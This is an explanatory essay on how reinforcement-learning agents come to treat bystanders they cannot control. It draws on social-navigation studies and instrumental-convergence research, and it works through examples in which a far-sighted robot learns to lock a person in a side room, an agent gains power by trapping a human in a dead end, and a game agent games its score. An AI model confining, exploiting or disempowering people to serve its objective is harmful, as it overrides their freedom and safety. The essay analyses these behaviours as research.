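# How learning agents come to treat bystanders they cannot control

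## A learning agent and a bystander it cannot control

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that gets the highest total. Many such agents share their surroundings with bystanders, which are people, animals or other agents that neither use the agent nor are controlled by it. A bystander can hinder the agent's task (disruption), and the agent can hinder what the bystander is doing (interference).

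In *Disentangling Interaction using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rother, Weisswange and Peters describe a robot that assists a group of older adults. One resident asks it for a sandwich, and while it is making one, another resident starts cooking for herself. The robot and the cook both need the fridge, but they have no common goal. Rother and colleagues expect people to reject a robot that overrides the cook's right to make her own meal, and also one that drops its task whenever someone else is near. But the person who ordered the sandwich cares about the sandwich, and the engineers who wrote the robot's reward may not have considered the cook. If they didn't, the way the robot treats her is a by-product of its training.

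### The parts of the problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, described in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024). The state s describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the cook are standing, what each is holding and whether the fridge is open. An action a is something the robot can do, such as stepping left, opening the fridge or waiting. A transition rule P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that state s' comes next if the robot takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. The reward r is the number the agent receives after each step. In the simulated kitchen that Rother and colleagues built, the reward is 20 for a finished dish and −0.01 for every time step. A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities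 of the actions, for each state, and training is a search for a better policy.

Better means a higher expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one at γ = 0.5, and about a third as much at γ = 0.9. A penalty of c on every step, forever, has a discounted total of c/(1−γ). Albrecht and colleagues also interpret 1−γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step. Their example is a Mars rover whose battery may fail with probability 0.05 after each move, which gives γ = 0.95. On this reading, the agent can expect 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 2 at γ = 0.5 and 10 at γ = 0.9. They stress that γ is part of the objective, not a setting that engineers may tune to make learning run more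 smoothly. Changing γ changes the problem and may change the best policy.

The agent usually starts out knowing neither the transition rule nor the reward function. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from doing a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what has just happened:

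Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. The update uses only the reward and the next state, not what caused that state, so it is the same whether the cook or a draught closed the fridge.

### The bystander inside the environment

This indifference to causes has an exact form. Let b be the cook's action, and let π_B(b|s,a) be the probability that she does b when the state is s and the robot does a. What happens next now depends on both of them, through P(s'|s,a,b). Suppose she is a fixed bystander, meaning that her policy does not change while the agent learns. Then one can average over everything she might do:

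P'(s'|s,a) = Σ_b π_B(b|s,a) P(s'|s,a,b)

The result is an ordinary transition rule that no longer contains her action, and the same averaging removes her action from the reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states this as a proposition about games in general: if every other player's policy stays fixed, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process whose optimal policy is exactly a best response to the others. In that paper all players move at once, so b depends only on s. Letting b depend on a as well covers a bystander who sees the robot's move before making her own.

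Each time the robot reaches for the fridge, there is an independent 30% chance that the cook is standing in front of it. The robot fails when she is there and succeeds otherwise, so its success rate is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. It would have the same success rate in an empty kitchen with a fridge latch that sticks 30% of the time. If the rewards also match, the two kitchens pose the same problem, and a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other. The robot learns about a person the way it learns about a door or the weather. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly describes how an agent can treat the others as one more source of unmodelled "noise" and apply single-agent methods.

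A robot with a good camera records more about the cook than whether she is in the way. Its policy can depend on where she is looking and what she has on the stove. But training gives those details weight only as far as they help predict the robot's own reward. If the robot stands at the fridge so long that her onions burn, the burnt onions change the state without changing the reward.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, deliberately adopt this picture. They treat the other agents as part of the environment, with fixed policies that the designer cannot control or influence with incentives, because in many real settings a learning agent will not be able to compel people to cooperate. They cite Amodei and colleagues' observation that an objective which covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".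 Their extreme case comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose sole task is to fetch coffee kills everyone in the coffee shop who stands between it and the purchase. Their remedy is to add the other agents' prospects to the reward. An indifferent agent is still less bad than a malicious one, because it harms a bystander only when it gains by doing so, and it will also help her when it gains from that.

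### Bystanders that ignore, react or learn

The bystander's policy b can be fixed and still respond to the agent, because it may depend on where the agent is and what it does. In *The Sidewalk Problem*, Isele and Fujimura trained agents to reach a goal along a narrow strip while another walker crossed their path. In the grid version of the task, some of the other walkers moved at random. These mostly acted as obstacles, and the agent learned a policy that often got round them. A second kind of walker recomputed its shortest path at every step, counting squares near the agent as longer, so it swerved. Against that walker, the agent tended to head straight for its goal, which saved it a small penalty for leaving the centre line and left the other walker to adjust. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, but the other walker's policy differed. The evidence is thin, since Isele and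 Fujimura averaged over three runs and do not report how often each side made room, but the direction of the result is what we would expect from the averaging formula.

Some bystanders also remember how the agent has behaved. Garrido-Merchán extends the proposition to players with a finite memory by adding the contents of that memory to the state. (If the agent cannot observe them, it has to infer them from what it has seen, which makes the problem harder but keeps it a single-agent problem.) The worked example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The agent's opponent plays tit-for-tat, repeating whatever the agent did in the round before, so to the agent it is a machine with two states. At γ = 0.6 the best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating,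 which is worth 7.81 against 7.5 for steady cooperation. At γ = 0.8 steady cooperation is worth 15 and alternating only 13.9. Steady cooperation becomes the better policy once γ exceeds 2/3. A far-sighted agent cooperates because it gives more weight to the bad round that follows each defection, not out of concern for the other player.

Once the bystander learns, the averaging no longer yields a fixed rule. Her policy π_B shifts from week to week, and P' shifts with it, so what the agent is trying to learn keeps changing. Garrido-Merchán points out that Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge, and Albrecht and colleagues describe how two learners can cycle, each adapting to the other's last change. People do learn about the machines around them. A visitor who meets the sandwich robot once is close to a fixed bystander, but a resident who has lived with it for a year is not, and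 she may have learned whether it stops when she shouts.

### Coexistence, teamwork and zero-sum games

Rother and colleagues call situations like the kitchen coexistence environments. The agents affect one another's performance, most likely because they share space or resources, but each could in principle reach its goal. If one cook cannot finish without a carrot that only the other can reach, the situation is cooperative instead. A conflict over a resource still counts as coexistence if it only leaves someone with a worse result, but a contest that only one side can win does not.

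The closest research field is ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) characterises the field by three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to agree on a plan beforehand, it cannot change its teammates' policies, and everyone has a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, provided these do not conflict with the common task. In the survey's example of a football match among strangers, a forward's contract may pay for goals and a midfielder's for assists, but both are playing for the team. The sandwich robot meets the first two assumptions but not the third, because the cook has no stake in the sandwich.

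Most of the field has studied cases less like the kitchen one than its definition requires. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, report that in the vast majority of existing work, the agent and all its teammates have the same reward function. They drop that assumption. In one of their tasks, two agents collect fruit, and one may want apples while the other wants oranges, so the agent has to learn when to cooperate and when to work alone. But deciding whether to join another agent is still different from deciding what to do about somebody standing in the way.

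The shared reward also defines what counts as success. Rother and colleagues observe that coexistence has no such standard. An outsider might call the fair outcome best, while a self-interested agent would look to its own return and help others only when it expected to benefit later. They report both the agent's own reward and the sum of rewards for everybody present.

Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, are at the other end. An agent trained in such a game has a direct reason to harm its opponent. The sandwich robot has no such reason, because it gets no reward for burnt onions. Isele and Fujimura add that a domain can lean towards rivalry or partnership even if nobody wrote this into the reward. Foragers in a place with little food are in effect rivals, because what one collects the other cannot have, while drivers are in effect partners, because a crash is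 bad for both. This kind of partnership gives a bystander some protection, but only against harms that also hurt the agent.

Coexistence is a general-sum game, in which interests neither coincide nor oppose each other completely. According to Garrido-Merchán's classification, these games are the difficult case. A central planner with one shared reward can treat the whole team as a single agent, and an algorithm can compute the well-defined value of a two-player zero-sum game, but general-sum games have no comparable simplification. Holding everyone else's policy fixed turns the game into an ordinary problem that any single-agent method can handle, but the solution optimizes only for the agent's interests.

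### Four responses and what they cost

When a bystander disrupts an agent's task, the agent can respond in four main ways. Avoidance means protecting the task by keeping away from the bystander, as when the robot fetches cheese from the pantry because the cook is at the fridge. Containment means protecting the task by removing her ability to act, through blocking, shutting in or freezing, as when the robot parks across the kitchen door while she is out of the room. Exploitation means gaining from her reactions by provoking or relying on them, as when the robot rolls at her because she jumps back. Accommodation means accepting a loss so that she can go on with what she is doing, as when the robot waits until she has finished at the fridge. These terms describe what the agent does and with what effect, not its motives.

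A small calculation shows how training might select among ways of treating a bystander. A delivery robot makes the same trip repeatedly, and each time a bystander blocks the corridor with probability 0.5. The robot must choose its route before it can see whether the corridor is clear. Taking a clear corridor carries no penalty, but waiting at a blocked one carries a penalty of 8, so a robot that always takes the corridor and waits when it is blocked has an average penalty of 4 per trip. A detour carries a penalty of 3 on every trip. The robot can also lock the bystander in a side room, which carries a one-time penalty of 12 and keeps the corridor clear permanently. If the bystander steps aside when driven at, the robot can instead keep driving, with a penalty of 1 per trip. Penalties are negative rewards, so the best policy is the one with the lowest discounted total penalty.

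| Response | Cost | Total | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (accommodation) | 4 per trip | 4/(1−γ) | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| Detour (avoidance) | 3 per trip | 3/(1−γ) | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Lock in (containment) | 12 once | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Press on (exploitation) | 1 per trip | 1/(1−γ) | 2 | 4 | 10 |

In the first case, the bystander does not step aside, so the last row is unavailable. The detour is better for the robot at γ = 0.5, and locking the bystander in is better at γ = 0.9. The better choice switches at γ = 0.75, where the two carry equal penalties. If γ is read in terms of a chance of stopping, 0.75 corresponds to an expected four trips, and four detours carry a total penalty of 12. A robot that expects to make more than four trips does better by locking the bystander in.

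The far-sighted robot does not choose the lock immediately. Suppose its estimates all start at zero and it updates them together in sweeps, with γ = 0.9. The estimated penalty for detouring is 3, 5.7, 8.1 and 10.3 after the first four sweeps. On the fifth it would reach 12.3, which exceeds the penalty of 12 for using the lock, so the robot switches to the lock. An engineer who inspected the policy after the third sweep would find a robot that keeps out of the way. Learning by trial and error may take much longer, because the robot has to try the lock, incur a penalty of 12 instead of 3, and then make enough trips for its estimates to reflect the long-term benefit.

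If the bystander does step aside, pressing on is the best option at all three values of γ in the table. It remains the best option until γ passes 11/12 (about 0.92), after which the lock is best again.

Waiting is never the best option with these figures, but it can be if the bystander blocks the corridor on three trips in ten instead of five. Waiting then carries an average penalty of 2.4 per trip, which is less than the detour's. A robot with γ below 0.8 will wait, and an onlooker might well call it considerate. A robot with γ above 0.8 will lock the door, again assuming that the bystander does not step aside. Other changes also alter the best choice. If the side room has no lock, the far-sighted robot goes back to the detour. If the penalty for locking is 60 instead of 12, the detour is best at γ = 0.9, and locking is best only above 0.95.

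The table has no entry for what the bystander loses. The totals are the same whether the person in the side room has a comfortable chair or needs her medicine. The robot's response therefore depends on the rewards and penalties, the available actions, and how far into the future the objective counts rewards. It requires no hostility in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the racing game CoastRunners. The designers used the game's own score as the reward, and the targets were placed so that an agent could score highly without finishing the course. Predicting such behaviour requires considering the entire environment as well as the reward function. For the corridor robot, the environment includes the lock on the side room and how a person reacts when a machine drives at her.

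Far-sightedness can also help or harm the other party. A higher discount factor made the agent cooperate with the tit-for-tat player, because that player could answer bad treatment in the next round. The person in the side room cannot respond, and a higher discount factor makes things worse for her.

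## Learning to keep clear of people in the way

The corridor robot took the detour when that route had the lowest total penalty. Engineers who build robots for crowded places usually want this behavior, so they add a penalty to the reward for getting close to people. Their field is called social navigation, the study of how robots should move among people. Much of these robots' apparent politeness comes from three or four numbers in the reward.

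### A reward with a price on closeness

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while simulated people walked across a circle eight metres wide. At every step the robot observes each person's position, velocity and size. It knows its own goal and preferred speed, but not where anyone else is heading. The reward depends on d, the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during that step:

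- −0.25 for a collision (d below 0)
- −0.1 + d/2 if d is below 0.2
- +1 for reaching the goal
- 0 otherwise

The 0.2 metres is the discomfort distance. The penalty starts from nothing there and grows to 0.1 as the gap closes.

The robot chooses among 80 moves, which combine five speeds with sixteen headings. For each move, it predicts the next state, and a neural network estimates the return from that state onwards. The robot then takes the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimate. The network first learns from 3,000 demonstrations by ORCA, a hand-written rule for avoiding collisions in which each party is supposed to do its share of the dodging. It then refines its estimates over 10,000 episodes of trial and error.

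This reward has no penalty for being slow, but the discount factor of 0.9 still favours reaching the goal sooner. For a robot with a preferred speed of one metre per second, the discount applies once per second, so a goal ten seconds away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, and a goal eleven seconds away is worth 0.314. Suppose the straight path takes ten seconds and would immediately bring the robot within 10 centimetres of somebody for a single step. The penalty of 0.05 reduces the value of that path to 0.299, so a detour that adds one second is better. At 15 centimetres the penalty is 0.025, and the straight path is better. A detour that adds two seconds is worth 0.282, so the straight path is better even at 10 centimetres. By choosing the penalty and the discount factor, the designers have set how much delay the robot will accept for a stranger's comfort, whether or not they thought of it that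 way.

The test results are consistent with this account. In 500 runs among people who reacted to it, the best version of the robot always reached its goal, taking 10.6 seconds on average, and spent 3% of the time within someone's discomfort distance. ORCA, with a slightly enlarged safety margin, never entered that distance, but it took 12.3 seconds and earned less reward. In one crowded scene, a simpler version of the trained robot slowed down and waited, while the full version turned to pass behind two people who were about to cross its path, which most onlookers would call polite.

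Other rewards have no discomfort distance. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues worked with corridors and doorways, where there is less room to swerve. Their robot receives +1 at the goal, −1 for a collision and −0.001 per time step, plus smaller terms for following a planned route. The collision penalty is the same for a person as for a wall, and the reward doesn't make a near miss with a person any worse than one with a wall. A policy trained on a corridor, a door and a crossing succeeded in about 95% of runs in three more complicated simulated layouts.

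Xie and Dames (2023), in *DRL-VO*, object that distance alone is a poor measure of risk. People follow one another closely when they walk the same way, and leave more room for somebody coming towards them. Xie and Dames therefore penalise headings likely to lead to a collision, given how each pedestrian is moving. They make the robot solely responsible for avoiding collisions because it cannot control what people do. After training in a single simulated environment, their robot drove through real crowds on a university campus without further training.

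### The freezing robot problem

Older navigation systems use a planner instead of learning from reward. The planner predicts where each person will walk, marks those areas as forbidden and searches for a path through what remains. Predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the forbidden area around each person grows. In a dense crowd the areas merge and the planner finds no path. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, analysed this "freezing robot" problem, in which the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe beyond a certain level of complexity, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres even though a usable path typically exists.

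Earlier researchers had tried to solve this problem with better prediction, but Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with it. If people are walking shoulder to shoulder down a hallway towards the robot, even a perfect forecast of where they would walk in the robot's absence contains no gap. A gap opens because people make room for whatever is coming, as they do for one another. In the notation of the averaging formula, the people follow a policy π_B(b|s,a), which depends on the robot's action, but the planner uses a policy that doesn't.

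They instead predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The model starts with a separate forecast for each walker. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for each pair of agents, human or robot, at each moment. The factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls as they approach each other, so the most likely combinations are those in which the people and the robot all make a little room for each other. The robot then follows its own path in the most likely combination.

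Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The planner that ignored cooperation tended to creep along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them. It was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 for the joint model. A simpler planner, which drove straight ahead and slowed for anybody in its path, was always safe but stopped moving once there were more than about 0.55 people per square metre.

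An operator walked within a few metres of the robot on every run, and people may have made room for the operator too. But that would have affected all the planners, so it probably doesn't explain a threefold difference. One concern is that the robot moved more safely because it relied on people to step aside, which could easily turn into exploiting them.

Learned policies can stall as well. Under the reward of Chen and colleagues, a robot that stands still receives zero reward as long as nobody comes near it. If reaching the goal is worth 0.35 and each step through the crowd incurs a penalty of 0.05, seven steps cancel the gain, and standing still is better than taking any more. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) observed stalling when they retrained the robot with various fixed discomfort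 distances. It often hit people when the distance was zero and often ran out of time when the distance was above 0.1 metres.

### More room for unpredictable people

Pohland and colleagues therefore let the distance vary from person to person. Their robot gives a wide berth to people whose movements it cannot predict and passes normally by everyone else. To train it, they needed simulated people who were unpredictable to a known degree. Each one follows ORCA mixed with random motion:

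action = (1 − ρ) × ORCA action + ρ × random action

At ρ = 0, the person walks exactly as ORCA prescribes. Training began with such people, and the researchers raised the maximum ρ by 0.1 every 2,000 episodes until it reached 0.5. A separate network learned to estimate ρ from a person's recent speed and acceleration. The discomfort distance in the reward became ρ + 0.2 metres, which is 0.2 metres for a perfectly predictable person and 0.7 metres for one at ρ = 0.5. At 0.1 metres from a person, the penalty per step is six times as large for ρ = 0.5 as for ρ = 0.

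The test used 100 scenarios with up to twenty simulated people, who followed a mixture of three walking rules with varied settings. Chen and colleagues' original robot collided 153 times and the modified one 28 times, 82% fewer. The modified robot spent 11% of its time in people's personal space, compared with 17% for the original. In the hardest 5% of scenarios, it spent 36% of its time there, compared with 55%. Its journeys took about as long as the original's.

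The extra distance may explain less of this improvement than the headline figure suggests. A version trained among erratic walkers, but with the old reward and no estimate of ρ, had 39 collisions, so variety in training accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the estimate without changing the reward raised collisions to 84. The new reward mattered more in a separate test of 500 runs with increasingly random walkers, where only the complete version maintained its success rate.

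Pohland and colleagues also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot kept further away from people who stood still or stopped, because all the people in its training simulation had been in constant motion. The policy therefore treats people as unpredictable when they behave unlike those in the simulation, even if they are only waiting at a bus stop. The extra distance does no harm on a wide pavement, but Pohland and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well in tight spaces, where the robot cannot keep that far away.

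### Who gives way when both sides learn

So far only the robot has been learning. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents at once on a 64-by-64 grid. Each started at one edge and had to reach the opposite one. They met head-on in one version, and their paths crossed at right angles in the other. Both received a reward for reaching the target edge, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step. Each learned with a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network supplies the estimates.

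Although the set-up was symmetrical, one agent went straight to its target and the other did all the avoiding. When they met head-on, the second agent moved out of the way, and at the crossing it waited. The roles depended on which agent happened to find the reward at the far edge first. That agent began to refine its route into a straight line, and the other had to learn alongside an agent that already did not swerve.

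Reddi and Vinnicombe explain the outcome by comparing three returns: r_s for a straight run without a collision, r_a for a run that includes avoidance, and r_d for a crash, with r_s > r_a > r_d.

| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | both get r_d | A gets r_s, B gets r_a |
| **A avoids** | A gets r_a, B gets r_s | both get r_a |

When A avoids and B goes straight, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same holds with the roles reversed. Mutual avoidance is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go straight and save itself the effort of avoiding. The pattern resembles Hawks and Doves, a model of animal conflict from the 1970s in which an aggressive strategy and a peaceful one coexist.

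The table does allow one symmetrical equilibrium, in which each agent goes straight at random with probability (r_s − r_a)/(r_s − r_d). That is 2% if r_s is 10, r_a is 8 and r_d is −90. Both agents would then average 8, the same as one that always gives way, and they would crash once in 2,500 meetings. Q-learning is unlikely to settle there, because its final policy always takes the action with the highest estimated return.

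Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many times they repeated the training, so their finding illustrates an outcome that has a sound explanation, but does not measure how often it occurs. It also shows that a penalty for collisions leads one agent or another to give way, but does not determine which. An agent that has learned to go straight has the same reward function as the one that steps aside, and if it met a person, the person would have to step aside.

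### Signalling which side to take

Two people who meet on a pavement sometimes step to the same side, then both to the other, and so on. Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, call this the "sidewalk salsa". People usually avoid it by signalling their intentions through where they walk and which way they face. Siebinga and Abbink wanted a robot to learn such signals, so they trained it against a computer model of a pedestrian.

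The modelled pedestrian plans its own path and estimates the robot's path from the robot's position and heading. It uses both to judge the risk of collision, and changes its plan when this perceived risk exceeds a threshold. The simulated sidewalk was 15 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and training ran for 12,000 episodes. The robot was alone for the first 1,000, the pedestrian stood still for the next 1,000, and after that the pedestrian walked. The reward favoured progress and a steady speed and heading, with heavy penalties for collisions and for leaving the sidewalk. A second, "risk-averse" robot also received a minor penalty based on the risk the pedestrian perceived. For comparison, a third robot used social forces, an older hand-written model in which walkers repel one another.

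Siebinga and Abbink then simulated 200 encounters for each robot. None of the 600 encounters ended in a collision, so the robots differed only in their effect on the pedestrian. The social-forces robot kept to the middle until it was close, and the pedestrian's perceived risk nearly always reached the threshold. The basic learner picked a side as early as it could, which lowered the perceived risk considerably. The risk-averse robot stayed in the middle until it was near enough for its heading to affect the pedestrian's belief, and then steered visibly away. Hardly any of its pedestrians reached their threshold or had to steer or sidestep much.

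The two learned paths looked much alike, but one small term in the reward changed how hard the pedestrian had to work. That term measures the encounter's effect on the bystander, whereas the rewards described earlier count only gaps and collisions. It is also the hardest part to transfer to the street, because in training the robot had access to a number inside the pedestrian model that no sensor measures in a real person. Siebinga and Abbink warn that nobody has yet validated the model on real pedestrians. Their robots also swerved before the pedestrian was in range and sped up near the end to collect the final reward sooner.

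### People who block the robot on purpose

All of these methods assume that people want to get past the robot. During one of the cafeteria runs, a diner who noticed that the robot turned on the spot when blocked moved around with it to stay in front. Trautman and colleagues call this the "robot dance". Keeping clear of someone who keeps moving into the robot's way is a different problem, because that person can close any gap the robot finds.

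IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes a study that Dražen Brščić and colleagues presented in 2015. They sent a remotely operated humanoid robot, Robovie 2, to patrol a shopping complex in Osaka, Japan. When somebody obstructed it, the robot politely asked the person to step aside, and if that failed it went the other way. Unsupervised children, particularly in groups, blocked it deliberately. Some kicked and punched it, and one called it an idiot eight times. The survey *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* mentions such bullying as an example of behaviour that researchers discover only when they put robots among the public.

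Brščić and colleagues used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs, rather than using reinforcement learning, and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move. The robot estimated the probability of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many people were nearby, and whether they were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it headed for a busier area or a taller person so that an adult could intervene. In trials in the real mall, this planning made abuse less frequent.

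The robot thus protected its patrol without touching or restraining anyone. In a companion study, researchers interviewed 23 of the children who had behaved badly. According to IEEE Spectrum, 74% described the robot as human-like, and half believed they were causing it stress or pain. Most said they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed what they were doing. A robot that turns round when blocked gives these children a reaction to watch, which may partly explain why leaving early works better than retreating once the trouble has started.

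### What avoidance costs

When there is space, avoidance hardly inconveniences the bystander. The robot takes a slightly longer path, and the person may not notice. Avoidance works less well when space is short or when the robot should be serving the person it avoids.

A robot that freezes in a doorway avoids hitting people but blocks their way. Trautman and colleagues add that people cannot tell whether a stationary robot has broken down or is waiting for them to pass. For a delivery robot, the timeouts that Pohland and colleagues counted would mean parcels that arrive late or not at all. They measured the robot's progress and its intrusions into people's space, but not how long pedestrians had to wait.

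The mall robot's rule can make it avoid people who have not obstructed it. The rule treats a height below 1.4 metres as a sign of risk, so the robot may leave when a well-behaved group of children wants to ask it for directions. Someone in a wheelchair is often below that height too. If a robot's job is to give directions or carry medicine, the people it avoids do not get the service, but a record of collisions and incidents will show only an improvement.

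Many robots avoiding obstacles at once can also crowd a sidewalk. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports on a cluster of Coco delivery robots that a runner filmed at the end of August. Coco said that a deployment error had made several of them reroute simultaneously as they left their station. That points to a fault in how the fleet was sent out and is not evidence of what the robots had learned. But a robot that tries to keep clear of people also reroutes when its way is blocked, and a sidewalk has limited room for robots doing so. McClure (2026), in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, complains more generally that delivery robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or the sidewalk. Those rules include when to keep out of the way and when to keep moving, but a penalty for getting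 too close to people covers only the first.

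## Learning to block, shut in or freeze the bystander

An agent that only keeps clear of a bystander leaves her free to get in the way again. The corridor robot with a high discount factor prevented this by locking the bystander in a side room, but that result depended on penalties invented for the example. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) averaged over many randomly drawn goals so that its results would not depend on any one set of numbers.

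### What it is worth to hold someone in place

Their experiments put two agents on a grid. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. H trains first, learning a separate best policy for each of many reward functions while A moves at random. The researchers then freeze those policies and train A against them, with reward functions of its own. They justify this order by arguing that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people do that the human would seem to stand still. H is therefore a bystander that keeps the policies that were best before A had learned anything.

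The value of a state to an agent is its POWER, the average reward per step that the agent can expect from the next step onwards:

POWER(s,γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the expected return from state s. R(s) is the immediate reward in that state, which the formula subtracts because POWER counts only future reward. E averages over the sampled goals of both agents, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so POWER does too. For H, V(s) is the return from its old policies, so H's POWER measures what it still gets with A present, which may be less than the most it could get.

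A three-by-three grid has 81 states, one for each combination of the two agents' positions. When the agents always had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every state. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner.

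The next experiment mixed the two cases by giving a pair of agents identical reward functions with probability β and unrelated ones otherwise, so β is the correlation between their goals. The correlation between their POWERs rose to zero when β reached about 0.2. On this grid, goals had to overlap somewhat before the agents stopped valuing positions as rivals do. Another way of mixing the goals would give a different threshold.

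The two agents could walk through each other on the small grid, so the conflict came from their rewards, not from blocking. Each reward function assigns a separate random value to every combination of positions, so what H earns depends on where A is standing. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, A could not affect H and the correlation would be zero. The sandwich robot falls in between, because the cook's position barely affects its reward unless she is at the fridge. The figure of −0.5 therefore doesn't show how often the robot and the cook would be in conflict.

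Blocking became possible in a larger experiment, a seven-by-seven maze with 31 open squares, when Harris and simonsdsuo added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same square. Their goals were again unrelated. The rule changed the correlation between their POWERs in opposite directions, depending on how far-sighted they were:

| | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
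| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Two short-sighted agents that stand side by side each lose a possible move. In one pair of neighbouring positions, H's POWER dropped from 0.680 to 0.640 once A became solid. Both have less POWER when they are close together, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which makes them slightly less opposed.

The far-sighted A had its highest POWER in a few states where H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from being able to close the exit. H's POWER was much lower in those states than elsewhere. A probably gains POWER there because its reward depends on both agents' positions, and being able to keep H in a dead end gives A some control over both.

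When the researchers tried different discount factors, they noticed that this blocking option became valuable fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. The jump surprised them, and they report it as an anecdote, without data. The corridor robot also switched at a threshold, but different goals should have different thresholds, so averaging over goals should make the change gradual. The jump should therefore be measured properly before anyone relies on it.

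### From valuable positions to behaviour

POWER measures how good a position is across many goals. Harris and simonsdsuo did not count how often A actually shut H in. Predicting that A would do so requires a version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as resources, survival or power. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of an AI catastrophe.

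The argument depends on the distinction between two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

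The maze is evidence for Goal Realization. Thorstad's reason for doubting the step to Goal Pursuit is weaker there, because A has no scruples to weigh against its reward. If A's reward function gives the most reward for shutting H in, then doing so is the optimal policy. But this doesn't show whether a real agent would have such a reward function.

The single-agent version of POWER comes from a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They proved that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Thorstad objects that shuffled rewards are little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. Somebody who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two values were swapped, but could not easily have ended up with them that way. Engineers do not draw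 reward functions at random either, yet the maze average includes goals that hardly anyone would write, such as a reward for having the human stand in one particular corner.

Thorstad also objects to how the modeller divides the world into states. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most shuffled rewards favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go in and stay. One could then make AI safe by building a Dreamland, which seems too easy. But if a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

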